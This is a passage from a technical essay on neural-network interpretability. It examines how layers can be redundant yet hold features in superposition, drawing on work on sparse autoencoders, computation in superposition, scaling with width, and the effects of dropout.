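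These figures assume that the threshold moves with the signal, as it would in a retrained probe. With 154 neurons, the signal is only 0.2, so a later layer whose threshold stayed at 0.5 would miss every feature. As in the four-neuron code, a probe can succeed where the network's own weights fail. A more powerful readout could also do better than the table shows. The compressed-sensing formula gives 38 neurons for this case, up to a constant factor, so the 154 neurons still determine which features are active unless that constant is above four. Whether the other 614 are redundant then depends on whether the network can carry out the search needed to identify those features.

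The derivation describes typical combinations of features, but some combinations cause much larger readout errors. For an average feature in the full layer, the five others that overlap with it most would together raise its readout to about 0.6 even when it is absent. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a linear readout needs a width almost proportional to k² to be accurate for every combination of k active features. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't reduce the required width by much.

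The required width is much smaller if the readout may fail on rare combinations of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that with random directions, a width on the order of k log n is enough for k active features out of n. For five active features out of 10,000, the formula gives 580 dimensions to keep every readout's error below half the signal with 99% probability. That leaves about a quarter of a 768-neuron layer to spare, and because the bound is conservative, fewer dimensions may be enough.

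A standard measure of how full a layer is would not reveal this slack. For directions of length 1, Elhage and colleagues' feature dimensionality is 1 divided by the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, one in an opposite pair scores 1/2 and one in the pentagon scores 2/5. The scores can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when toy models reach this limit, their features settle into regular arrangements such as polygons, in subspaces that don't interfere with each other.

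In the constructed layer, each of the 10,000 features has a feature dimensionality of about 0.07, for a total of 713 out of 768. By this measure the layer is 93% full, although a fifth of its neurons is enough for the 45-label task. Feature dimensionality describes how directions overlap, whereas redundancy also depends on how many features are active at once and how many the task needs.

### Why computing requires spreading

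In the constructed layer, every feature involves every neuron only because the directions are random. A network could store each feature in far fewer neurons. The pressure to spread features across neurons is stronger when the layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives, because a neuron involved in many computations will sometimes respond to the wrong inputs.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a layer that receives many on/off features and must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. The simplest design uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the AND of x₁ and x₂. For 1,000 inputs, this takes 499,500 neurons. In their alternative, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at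 least two inputs in its subset are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both inputs.

An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from the paper, shows how averaging helps. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with a probability of 5%. Each pair of inputs then shares about 25 neurons, and each neuron is shared by about 1,250 pairs. If both inputs of a pair are active along with one unrelated input, about one in 20 of the pair's neurons also receives the unrelated input and outputs 2 instead of 1. The average over all 25 neurons is about 1.05, close to the correct value of 1. A readout from only one of these neurons would be off by 1 in 5% of cases.

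This averaging makes the layer redundant even though it has no spare neurons for copies. If half the neurons disappear at random, a pair has about 12 left, and their average is still close to 1. But if the readout keeps its old weights of 1/25, it gives about 0.5, so its weights would have to double to bring the output back to about 1.

The number of neurons this design needs depends on whether the input features are in superposition. If each input feature has its own dimension, the number grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If m input features are in superposition, a single layer needs about √m neurons for a given error, ignoring logarithmic factors. A deep network needs about m^(2/3) because errors build up from layer to layer. The construction therefore alternates computing layers with layers that reduce the error.

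Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extend the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks that run inside a large one. If they represented each small-network neuron with a single large-network neuron, two small networks that shared a neuron would corrupt each other whenever both were active. They therefore represent each small-network neuron with a group of large-network neurons, whose size grows with the logarithm of the layer's width, and average over the group. More small networks then share each large-network neuron, but the averaging reduces interference by more than the extra sharing adds.

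Their calculation underestimated how quickly errors grow over several layers. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) give a corrected construction that copies each small-network neuron into S neurons, where S is greater than one. They call S the "embedding redundancy". Any two small networks can overlap in at most one neuron of each group of S, so an active small network can contribute at most 1/S of its signal to another's readout.

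In this construction, a network with D neurons per layer can run up to about D²/(z²w²) small networks of width w, where z is the number of small networks active at once, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of features a layer can store without computing on them grows exponentially with D, so computing uses up a layer's capacity much faster than storing does.

The rule about overlaps also limits how far the network can spread each neuron. With T small networks, S has to satisfy

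S(S − 1) ≤ (D/w)(D/w − 1)/T

With 1,000 neurons per layer and small networks of width 4, S can be at most 11 for 500 small networks and at most 6 for 2,000. Packing in more computations reduces redundancy, as coding theory would suggest, but doesn't eliminate it. With 2,000 small networks, the layer does the work of 8,000 neurons with 1,000 and may still have room for six copies of each. These are upper limits, and Linsefors and Bushnaq's method of assigning neurons doesn't reach them. *Rotations in Superposition*, a later post, describes a hand-built model that spreads the signal for whether a small network is active over six pairs of neurons. Its designers could not raise that number without breaking the overlap rule.

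These designs show what is possible, but others might need less spreading. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit that applies to any design. For a broad class of tasks, including pairwise ANDs, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. A layer near this limit would have little spare capacity. If it lost half its neurons, the maximum number of features it could compute would fall to roughly a quarter, and rearranging the remaining weights could not make up for the loss.

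Training doesn't necessarily produce any of these constructions. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a network with fewer neurons than features learned all 100 features about equally well when trained on the fourth power of its error, which penalizes large errors heavily. A baseline that computes half the features exactly and adds a constant offset for the others had about 26 times the network's loss. So at least some training objectives lead networks to share neurons between computations.

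It is less clear how widely trained networks spread each computation. The theoretical constructions mostly connect each feature to a small share of the neurons, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy version of the AND task. In Linsefors's preliminary experiments with toy models, circuits used small subsets of neurons only when she added noise to the inputs. This noise imitates the errors that a deeper layer would receive. If a feature uses all the neurons, every deletion weakens it a little, but it is harder to destroy this way than a feature that uses only a few.

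### Superposition or low-dimensional activations?

A layer may also keep working after losing random neurons for a simpler reason: its activations vary along few directions. If they vary along only 100, almost any 100 of its neurons determine all the others, whether or not the layer contains superposed features. The experiments on random subsets fit this explanation, because probes did about as well on random neurons as on the same number of principal components.

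That comparison can't distinguish between the explanations, because a random fifth of the neurons and the leading fifth of the components perform similarly under either one. Both sets capture nearly all the variance in a low-dimensional layer, and about a fifth of it in a layer whose variance is spread almost evenly over all directions. To tell the explanations apart, one also needs to know how much variance the sets capture.

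A direct test is to predict the deleted neurons from the kept ones by linear regression. In a low-dimensional layer, the prediction should be almost perfect. In the constructed layer with 768 neurons, each neuron is a different random mixture of 10,000 features. If the features are independent and equally common, 154 kept neurons would explain about 154/10,000, or 1.5%, of the variance of a deleted neuron. All 767 other neurons together would explain less than 8%.

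The typical correlation between two neurons in that layer is only about 0.01. A method that groups neurons by correlation would therefore find no redundancy, even though a task with 45 labels can be done without 80% of the neurons. This kind of spreading could explain why random subsets work. It could not explain the correlations between BERT's coordinates, though the residual stream may explain them.

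The explanations also lead to different predictions for more demanding tasks. If activations are low-dimensional, a probe's accuracy should stop improving once the number of kept neurons exceeds the number of dimensions, at about the same point for every task. If features are superposed and widely spread, accuracy should improve gradually, and tasks that depend on finer distinctions should need more neurons. ResNet50's last layer needed about 200 neurons for CIFAR10 but about 1,640 for Flowers, so its activations aren't confined to 200 dimensions. Most of their variance could still lie in 200 dimensions, with the differences between flowers in the other dimensions.

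Real layers may well be both redundant and superposed, with a few strong directions that account for most of the variance and many rare features that add little to it. Regression on the kept neurons would then predict the deleted neurons' activations almost perfectly but miss the rare features. To find these features, one could subtract the prediction from each deleted neuron's activation and train probes on the remainder. If these probes outperform probes trained only on the kept neurons, the deleted neurons carried information that the kept neurons did not, even if little of their variance was unexplained.

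## Do real layers hold more features than neurons?

Redundancy and superposition would also stop conflicting if real layers had fewer features than neurons. Such a layer could represent each feature with its own neuron and use the spare neurons to copy the important ones. Superposition would then occur in toy models but not in the networks where researchers found redundancy. Ruling this out requires showing that a trained layer holds more features than neurons, which is hard because nobody has a complete list of any language model's features.

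### Polysemantic neurons in layers with room to spare

Neurons can become polysemantic by accident, as well as through rotation or as protection against noise, so polysemantic neurons are not the reliable sign of a crowded layer that people often take them for. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues found this accidental kind in models with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights happen to favor the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity then keeps those features on that neuron. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports that Lecomte and colleagues also proved that such collisions can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features.

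Finding out whether a layer is full requires counting its features, because polysemantic neurons can make a layer look full when many of its neurons are unused. Suppose 768 features are each assigned at random to one of 768 neurons. About 200 neurons then get two or more features, which makes them polysemantic, while about 280 get exactly one and another 280, more than a third of the layer, get none. Even with 7,680 neurons, about 38 pairs of features would share a neuron. These numbers are only an illustration, since real training may separate some of the pairs.

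### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually estimate features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of directions, using only a few at a time from a learned set. Each direction is called a latent, and the researcher chooses how many there are. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero.

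Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the latents into a single count. They run the autoencoder on many inputs, add up how strongly each latent was active, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ, from which they calculate an entropy H and a number of effective features F:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H)

If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry these features without interference. They measure superposition as F/N, where N is the number of neurons, and a value above 1 means the layer is in superposition.

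To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into five neurons, at different levels of sparsity. Superposition measured through an autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the models' weights. This shows that the measure ranks toy models correctly, but the count could still be wrong for any particular network, because a measure that always gave twice the true value would have a perfect correlation.

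Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents each. For the MLP they call MLP 1, they report 5,600 effective features in the text, out of 21,000 latents that were active at all, but 10,000 in their plot of all the layers. In the plot's caption, they describe the 10,000 as 20 times the number of neurons.

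The "neurons" in this ratio are residual-stream coordinates. The autoencoders were trained on the MLP's output, which has 512 entries, so 10,000 features give a ratio of about 20, and the lower count gives about 11. Either count would put the output deep in superposition. The experiment did not measure the MLP's hidden layer, which has 2,048 neurons, so neither count shows how many features those neurons represent.

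The count was highest in the early MLPs and fell in the middle layers before rising again. This roughly fits the probing results of Gurnee and colleagues, who, according to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, found many features in superposition in early layers and more dedicated neurons in middle ones. Some layers may therefore have spare capacity while others have none.

Two algorithmic tasks gave the opposite result. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence, some trained and others compiled directly from a program, and compressed their residual streams into fewer and fewer dimensions. The compiled reversal model started with 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features, so F/N was about 0.3. Compression raised the ratio to 1 but never above it. With further compression, the models lost features and eventually stopped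 working. The sorting models behaved similarly, with about 10 effective features.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that these tasks lack sparsity because they use most of their features on every input. This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts for dense features. It also means that some networks have more dimensions than they need. In the original reversal model, about 33 of the 45 dimensions were unnecessary, for reasons unrelated to superposition.

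### How far to trust the counts

The results depend on the autoencoder's settings. In a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small parity tasks, Bereska and colleagues varied the number of latents from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F leveled off as they added latents. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer pieces, and with a penalty of 10 most features disappeared. They therefore recommend the measure for comparing networks under identical settings, such as versions of one network with and without dropout, but not as an absolute count, which is needed to tell whether F/N is above 1.

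The measure can be too high or too low. It gives little weight to rare features, so it can be far too low when a layer has many of them. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions has 100 common features that equally share 90% of the total activation, and 10,000 rare ones that equally share the other 10%. F is then about 219 and F/N is about 0.43, although the layer holds almost 20 features per dimension.

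Splitting has the opposite effect. A layer with two neurons could store how far north and how far east a place is from the center of a map. An autoencoder with 40 latents could spread its directions evenly around the plane and reconstruct each place's position from only the few directions closest to it. If the places are also spread evenly, F would be 40 and F/N would be 20, even though the layer has only two features and no superposition. The latents would even be easy to interpret, since each would respond to places in one compass direction.

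Interpretable latents are weak evidence that a layer is full, because random directions can look interpretable too. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the inputs that most strongly activated a random direction shared a recognizable theme about as often as those for a trained neuron. They also cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate latents and features that change with the random seed used in training.

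None of this shows that the Pythia counts are wrong. For the true F/N to be 1, splitting and duplication must have inflated the lower count 11-fold. The measure also misses rare features, which lowers the count. But nobody can check either error in a network whose features are unknown.

### Networks with known features

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model that avoids this problem and trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on each token. This forces the neurons to specialize. For example, one responds to words about planning and another to words about loud noises.

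To check this more systematically, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would fire on new text. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the specialized neurons, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. Random guessing would give 50%. The specialized neurons are imperfect features, but the model actually uses them, and their number is known.

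They let researchers test an autoencoder against the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on the output of a middle MLP, with exactly 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. It reproduced the output well, with a normalized squared error of 0.038 (0 would be perfect). But when they matched each neuron's output direction with the most similar latent, the average cosine similarity was only 0.465, where 1 means an identical direction. The best match among 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a layer accurately without finding the directions that the layer uses, even under ideal conditions. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, averaged 0.709.

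The same sparse MLP provides the most direct evidence on how features share neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the sparse one (the teacher). The student had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the teacher, with no limit on how many could fire, and it reached a normalized error of 0.078. For each teacher neuron, they recorded each student neuron's average activation when the teacher neuron fired. They also did the reverse for each student neuron.

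About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the activity correlated with a typical teacher neuron, while it took about 150 teacher neurons to account for the same share for a typical student neuron. One student neuron was linked most strongly to four unrelated teacher neurons, which were associated with body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

For the equation F × r = N × p, the student has F/N = 8, r ≈ 20 and p ≈ 150. The two sides come to about 164,000 and 154,000, which is close for such rough figures. If each teacher neuron counts as a feature, the student layer has far more features than neurons and still spreads each feature over many neurons, so a crowded layer does not have to store each feature as compactly as possible.

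Korznikov and colleagues measured average activity and didn't remove any student neurons, so their result doesn't show whether the student needs all 20 neurons or whether any 15 would do. The averages may also overstate the spreading. When one teacher neuron fires, seven others usually fire too, so the recorded activity includes the student's response to those seven. This may partly explain why teacher neurons that often fire together had more similar patterns in the student.

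Second, the student only had to reproduce the MLP's 256 outputs, not keep 8,192 neurons distinct. Eight teacher neurons fire per token, so the average one fires on about one token in a thousand. The student could have left out many of the rarest ones without adding much to its error. If all teacher neurons contributed equally and independently, an error of 0.078 would be like losing about 640 of them completely, which would still leave more than seven per student neuron. But if a small group of frequent neurons produces most of the output, the student could have lost many more.

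Third, the researchers imposed the compression, so the experiment shows what a dense layer can do when it has to imitate a sparse one. It doesn't show that ordinary training leads to the same result. There is a hint that it might, because the ordinary transformer in the interpretability test, which also had 1,024 neurons per MLP, predicted text as well as the sparse model with eight times as many, and its neurons were much harder to interpret. But two models can predict text equally well using different features.

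The smaller network from *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* shows that training can produce this kind of sharing without a teacher. It learned 100 features with 50 neurons. Shi and colleagues report that each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. They also tested this causally by moving one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons belonging to another. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

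However, this depended on the loss function. When the same network was trained on ordinary squared error, it computed only about half of the features, so it had no more features than neurons. Language models are trained on neither of these losses, so it is hard to predict from this experiment how they use their neurons.

### Adding neurons and adding width

If neurons are scarce, a network should improve when it gets more of them, even without additional weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this by splitting each neuron of a trained network into two or more and dividing its inputs among them. They removed a few of the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, then continued training.

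In the simplest example, the network has to decide whether a logical formula is true. The formula has eight clauses, each with four variables of its own, and is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true. With eight neurons, the network was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting these into 16 neurons raised accuracy to 99.4% when each clause's variables stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were split at random.

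Random splitting works because two clauses collide in a neuron only if it receives all eight of their variables. A neuron that keeps a random half of its inputs has about a 1 in 256 chance of keeping all eight. There are twice as many neurons, so collisions fall by a factor of about 128. But random splitting also breaks up clauses. If the 32 inputs of each of the eight neurons are split in half independently, about 43% of clauses have no neuron that receives all four of their variables, which may be why random splitting helped less.

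Kong and colleagues present this as evidence for superposition, but the original network had eight neurons for eight clauses, enough to give each clause its own neuron. Even so, it had learned clear patterns for only four of the clauses. This looks more like the accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues describe than a shortage of neurons.

Their other experiments are better evidence of a shortage of neurons. With the number of neurons fixed at eight, the benefit of splitting grew as they added clauses, up to about 16, and then leveled off. With the number of clauses fixed, the benefit shrank as they added neurons. Similarly, splitting helped image classifiers more when there were more classes to tell apart and less when the layer was wider. Neurons therefore seem to be scarce in narrow layers with demanding tasks, but not in wide layers with easy ones. This fits with Nanda and colleagues'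 finding that narrower layers in ResNet50 had a smaller share of removable neurons.

The networks generally did worse when the new neurons had overlapping inputs than when their inputs were separate, even with the same numbers of neurons and weights, so adding neurons was not enough by itself. Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small transformer language models with between 256 and 16,384 neurons per MLP. The loss kept falling across that whole range as the MLPs got wider, although each doubling lowered it by only about 2.6%. This continued improvement would be surprising if most of a layer were idle. But wider MLPs could also help by making training easier, so the result doesn't show that features outnumber neurons.

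For large language models, the main evidence concerns the width of the residual stream. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, first studied toy models with up to 10,240 features. They varied weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights, to make a model represent either only the most frequent features or nearly all of them. In the first case, the loss came from the missing features and fell with width at a rate that depended on how common those features were. In the second case, the loss came from interference and fell in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlap between two random directions in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*. At the same width, models with more superposition had a lower loss.

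They then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After allowing for the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

To connect this with superposition, Liu and colleagues treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature and look at the matrix that turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for each token. The vectors for 50,000 tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions, so some must overlap. If tokens count as features, this is a clear case of a real language model with more features than dimensions. But the designers created this case by choosing the vocabulary size, and Liu and colleagues didn't examine the MLPs' neurons. The squared overlaps between token vectors shrank roughly as 1/width, but so would those between random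 vectors.

Redundancy predicts the same exponent relating loss to width, so the exponent is not specific to superposition either. If many neurons do the same job, each with independent noise, averaging *m* of them divides the squared error by *m*. Liu and colleagues mention a model of this kind but object that it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. The objection is reasonable, since larger language models keep improving, but it relies on evidence other than the exponent.

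It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from width, because larger language models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses due to limited width and limited depth fall at similar rates. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 combinations of size and shape, with up to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, the best width grew only as the power 0.27. If a shortage of dimensions were the only limit on these models, the best use of additional parameters would have been to increase width instead of depth.

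## Does dropout make networks keep duplicate neurons?

Dropout favors storing features redundantly, even when neurons are scarce. If only one neuron carries a feature, the network loses that feature at every training step that switches the neuron off. A network can protect the feature by copying it onto neurons that carry nothing else, which produces duplicate neurons, or it can avoid duplicates by spreading the feature over many neurons that also carry other features.

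### Copying compared with spreading

The following arithmetic is an illustration and doesn't come from any paper. Suppose dropout switches off 10% of neurons at each training step. A feature stored on one neuron is then available 90% of the time. With two copies on separate neurons, at least one is available 99% of the time, and with three, 99.9%. But copies leave room for fewer features. If features don't share neurons, 100 neurons can hold 100 features with one neuron each, but only 50 with two each.

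Those percentages assume that one surviving copy is enough. If the readout adds up the neurons' contributions instead, its value depends on how many survive. Suppose a feature of strength 1 contributes equally through s neurons. Dropout usually scales up the neurons that stay on, so each neuron still contributes 1/s on average, with a variance of D/((1 − D)s²). The variance of the readout is then

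D / ((1 − D)s)

At a dropout rate of 0.1, this is 0.11 for one neuron, 0.056 for two and 0.011 for ten. The formula also holds when the neurons carry other features, as long as those features are inactive at the time. Spreading a feature over ten shared neurons therefore protects it better than giving it two duplicate neurons of its own, and the same ten can still represent other sparse features.

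However, sharing moves some of the noise to other features. Suppose one neuron holds the sum of two features and another holds their difference, both divided by √2. If only the first feature is active and dropout removes the second neuron, both features' readouts are 0.56, so they don't distinguish the active feature from the inactive one. The first feature's readout has half the variance it would have with a dedicated neuron, but the second feature's readout has the other half. The total variance is unchanged, so this kind of sharing doesn't help a linear network.

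A network with thresholds can gain a lot from spreading each feature across many neurons, because this splits the dropout noise into pieces small enough for the thresholds to remove. In the constructed layer where 10,000 features each involve all 768 neurons, dropout at a rate of 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.012 to each of the other readouts when one feature is active. Over 10,000 readouts, the squared noise adds up to about 1.4, far more than the 0.11 from a dedicated neuron, but readouts that ignore everything below 0.5 would remove practically all of it. With five features active, dropout increases the interference by only about 5%.

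Dropout should therefore favor spreading in layers with many sparse features, and copying in layers with spare neurons and few features. The two should also produce different activations. Copies are highly correlated, while neurons that share thousands of widely spread features can be almost uncorrelated. Spreading also makes neurons polysemantic, whereas a copy of a neuron that responds only to dogs has that same single meaning.

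### Experiments with and without dropout

The clearest evidence of copying comes from *Implicit regularization of dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022). Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to fit a curve through a few points, with and without dropout, from the same starting weights. Without dropout, each neuron's input weights stayed close to their random starting values. With dropout, the input weights gathered along a few shared directions, so many neurons responded to the same thing. Switching an already trained network to dropout had the same effect. Training on only two examples at a time, which also adds random noise, did not, so the effect seems specific to dropout rather than a result of noise in general.

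Zhang and Xu also derived why this happens. With a squared-error loss and dropout in the last hidden layer, the average loss under dropout equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

penalty = D / (2n(1 − D)) × (sum of squared contributions)

The sum adds the squares of every neuron's contribution to the output on each of the n training inputs. Suppose two neurons must together output 2 on each of two inputs. If each neuron contributes 1 on both inputs, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. If each neuron handles one input alone, the sum is 4 + 4 = 8. Both solutions fit the data exactly, but dropout penalizes the specialists more than the duplicates.

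These networks had little else to represent, so they had neurons to spare for duplicates. In one experiment, a large network was trained to match a network with a single hidden neuron, and the large network's neurons ended up pointing in only two directions. Zhang and Xu found a similar tendency in ResNet-18, an image classifier, where dropout reduced the number of distinct directions among neurons' input weights. But this network only had to sort images into ten classes. Zhang and Xu didn't test for copying in transformers, so it is unclear whether dropout has the same effect in a layer that has to represent thousands of features in limited space.

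Duplicates can also form without dropout. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, describe the same gathering of neurons in networks that start training with very small weights. The neurons form a few groups early in training, and the number of groups grows as the network learns more of its task. Finding duplicates in a trained network therefore doesn't show that dropout caused them.

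In a larger image network, dropout seems to have caused spreading instead. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, to recognize 365 kinds of scene. In one version, they added dropout that switched off half the units in the fifth layer at each step. They then deleted the units one at a time and recorded the largest loss of accuracy on any one kind of scene. This loss was much smaller in the version with added dropout.

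Spreading explains that result better than copying does. Copying could also explain it, since deleting one of two copies does little damage, but dropout greatly reduced the number of units that matched a recognizable visual concept too. Copies of a recognizable unit would still be recognizable. With dropout, the network's accuracy was 2% lower, and deleting units in the fourth layer, which didn't have dropout, did more damage. Making one layer more robust apparently made the network rely more on individual units in another.

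Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argue in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that dropout encourages only as many copies as a network needs to withstand the dropout rate used in training. They tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some with correct labels and others with random labels, which the networks had to memorize. They then removed increasing shares of the neurons.

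The networks trained on random labels behaved as predicted. Their accuracy started to fall soon after they had lost about the same fraction of neurons as dropout had removed in training. The networks trained on correct labels could lose many more neurons, and the dropout rate used in training made little difference. Their extra robustness must therefore have come from something other than dropout. Memorizing random labels takes up much more of a network's capacity than learning to recognize digits, so the difference fits the general pattern that redundancy increases when a network has neurons to spare.

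### The limit from coding theory

Marshall and Kirchner approach the question by calculating how much information can pass through layers with dropout. Let C be the amount that a layer could carry without dropout. If the network stores information with no redundancy, it loses a share D at every dropout layer. After L such layers, the remaining capacity is about

C(1 − D)^L

With error correction, which lets later layers restore missing information, nearly C(1 − D) can reach the end however many layers there are. For 12 layers at a dropout rate of 0.1, these formulas give about 28% of C without error correction and 90% with it. A deep network can thus gain more from redundancy than it loses in capacity at each layer, which explains why a network short of neurons might still keep some redundancy. This redundancy doesn't require duplicate neurons, because an efficient error-correcting code combines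 many pieces of information in each neuron instead of repeating them one at a time.

Marshall and Kirchner also trained a deep network to preserve its input through many dropout layers. After training, information about the input no longer fell exponentially with depth, so the network had learned some form of error correction, though they don't identify which.

Marshall and Kirchner's main experiment used an autoencoder for small photographs, trained at dropout rates of up to 80%. In each layer, they measured the spectrum of the activations, meaning how the activations' variance is divided among principal components. Higher dropout generally made the spectrum decay faster, leaving more of the variance in the leading components. They interpret this as greater redundancy.

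The faster decay suggests that the autoencoder used fewer directions for most of its activity, because spreading the same features over more neurons would not by itself speed up the decay. If 100 neurons carry 100 independent features of equal variance, all 100 components have the same variance, and rotating the features leaves the spectrum unchanged. If the neurons instead carry two copies each of 50 such features, 50 components hold all the variance. But Marshall and Kirchner estimated the rate of decay only from components 10 to 50, so the many rare features that a superposed layer might store in the smaller components would hardly affect their estimate.

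They also measured one language model, GPT-2 XL, and found that its spectrum decayed slowly throughout the network. By their measure, this is a sign of little redundancy, even though its training used dropout. There was no version of GPT-2 XL trained without dropout to compare it with, so the result doesn't show whether dropout made its code more redundant.

Their diagram of three kinds of code uses "superposition" to mean a dense code without protection against errors. That code cannot recover from dropout, while the one they call "polysemantic" can. These results are not evidence against superposition in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, which means that a layer has more features than dimensions. Such a layer may or may not be redundant, and widely spread features can survive dropout well, as in the layer of 768 neurons.

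### More polysemantic but less superposed

Bereska and colleagues measured how dropout affects the number of features in small networks. They trained the networks on three parity tasks, each of which requires determining whether the number of ones among four particular input bits is odd or even. The hidden layers had 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. As the rate rose, the number of effective features, which they derived from a sparse autoencoder, fell steadily, by up to half. The fall was sharpest in the narrow networks.

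Bereska and colleagues' explanation is that dropout makes each feature occupy more neurons, leaving room for fewer features. A wide network has neurons to spare, so it can add redundancy without losing as many features. This fits the results, but they didn't measure how many neurons each feature used, and they describe the experiment as preliminary.

Another possible explanation is that the networks failed to learn some of the features. Accuracy fell along with the feature count, and high dropout rates leave a narrow layer with few active neurons. At a rate of 0.9, a layer of 16 neurons has only 1.6 active on average, and none in 19% of training steps. The results at high rates therefore may not apply to a language model trained with a rate of 0.1. Some of the wider networks may also have had fewer features than neurons even without dropout, since three parity tasks don't require many features.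 In that case, dropout would have reduced the number of features without reducing superposition, because there was none.

*Superposition and Dropout*, a hackathon project, offers similar evidence. It tested toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues and found that dropout generally reduced superposition, though not in every setting where features differed in importance.

This is consistent with the idea that dropout makes neurons polysemantic, because under the equation F × r = N × p, a layer can represent fewer features while each neuron takes part in more. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 150 features, each on 4 neurons. The average neuron then takes part in 6 features. If dropout leads the network to keep only 120 features but spread each over 10 neurons, the average neuron takes part in 12. The layer is still in superposition, because it has more features than neurons, but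 less so than before.

To predict which features the network would give up, Bereska and colleagues cite *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022). Scherlis and colleagues use "capacity" for what the toy-model work calls feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Total capacity is limited, so giving more to one feature leaves less for the others. To minimize the loss, the network should give each additional unit of capacity to the feature where it lowers the loss most. The most important features may then get a full dimension each, those in the middle share dimensions, and the least important get no capacity.

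Scherlis and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a model that has to output a weighted sum of its squared features. Their formula can show what happens when redundancy uses up part of a layer. The example below uses invented numbers. Six features are each active on one input in 11, and the layer has three neurons. In the last column, redundancy has used up one neuron's worth of capacity. This is a simplification, since they don't study dropout.

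| Importance of the feature | Capacity with three dimensions | Capacity with two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |

When all three dimensions are available, the layer represents six features, and the most important one has a dimension to itself. With only two dimensions, the layer drops the least important feature, and the remaining five all share dimensions. So the layer has become less superposed, even though its most important feature is no longer separate from the rest.

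Capacity also doesn't change if all the directions rotate together. Dropout could therefore spread features over more neurons, and make those neurons more polysemantic, without changing the number of features. A measure of superposition would then show no change even though the layer had become more robust.

### Can dropout explain the redundancy in BERT?

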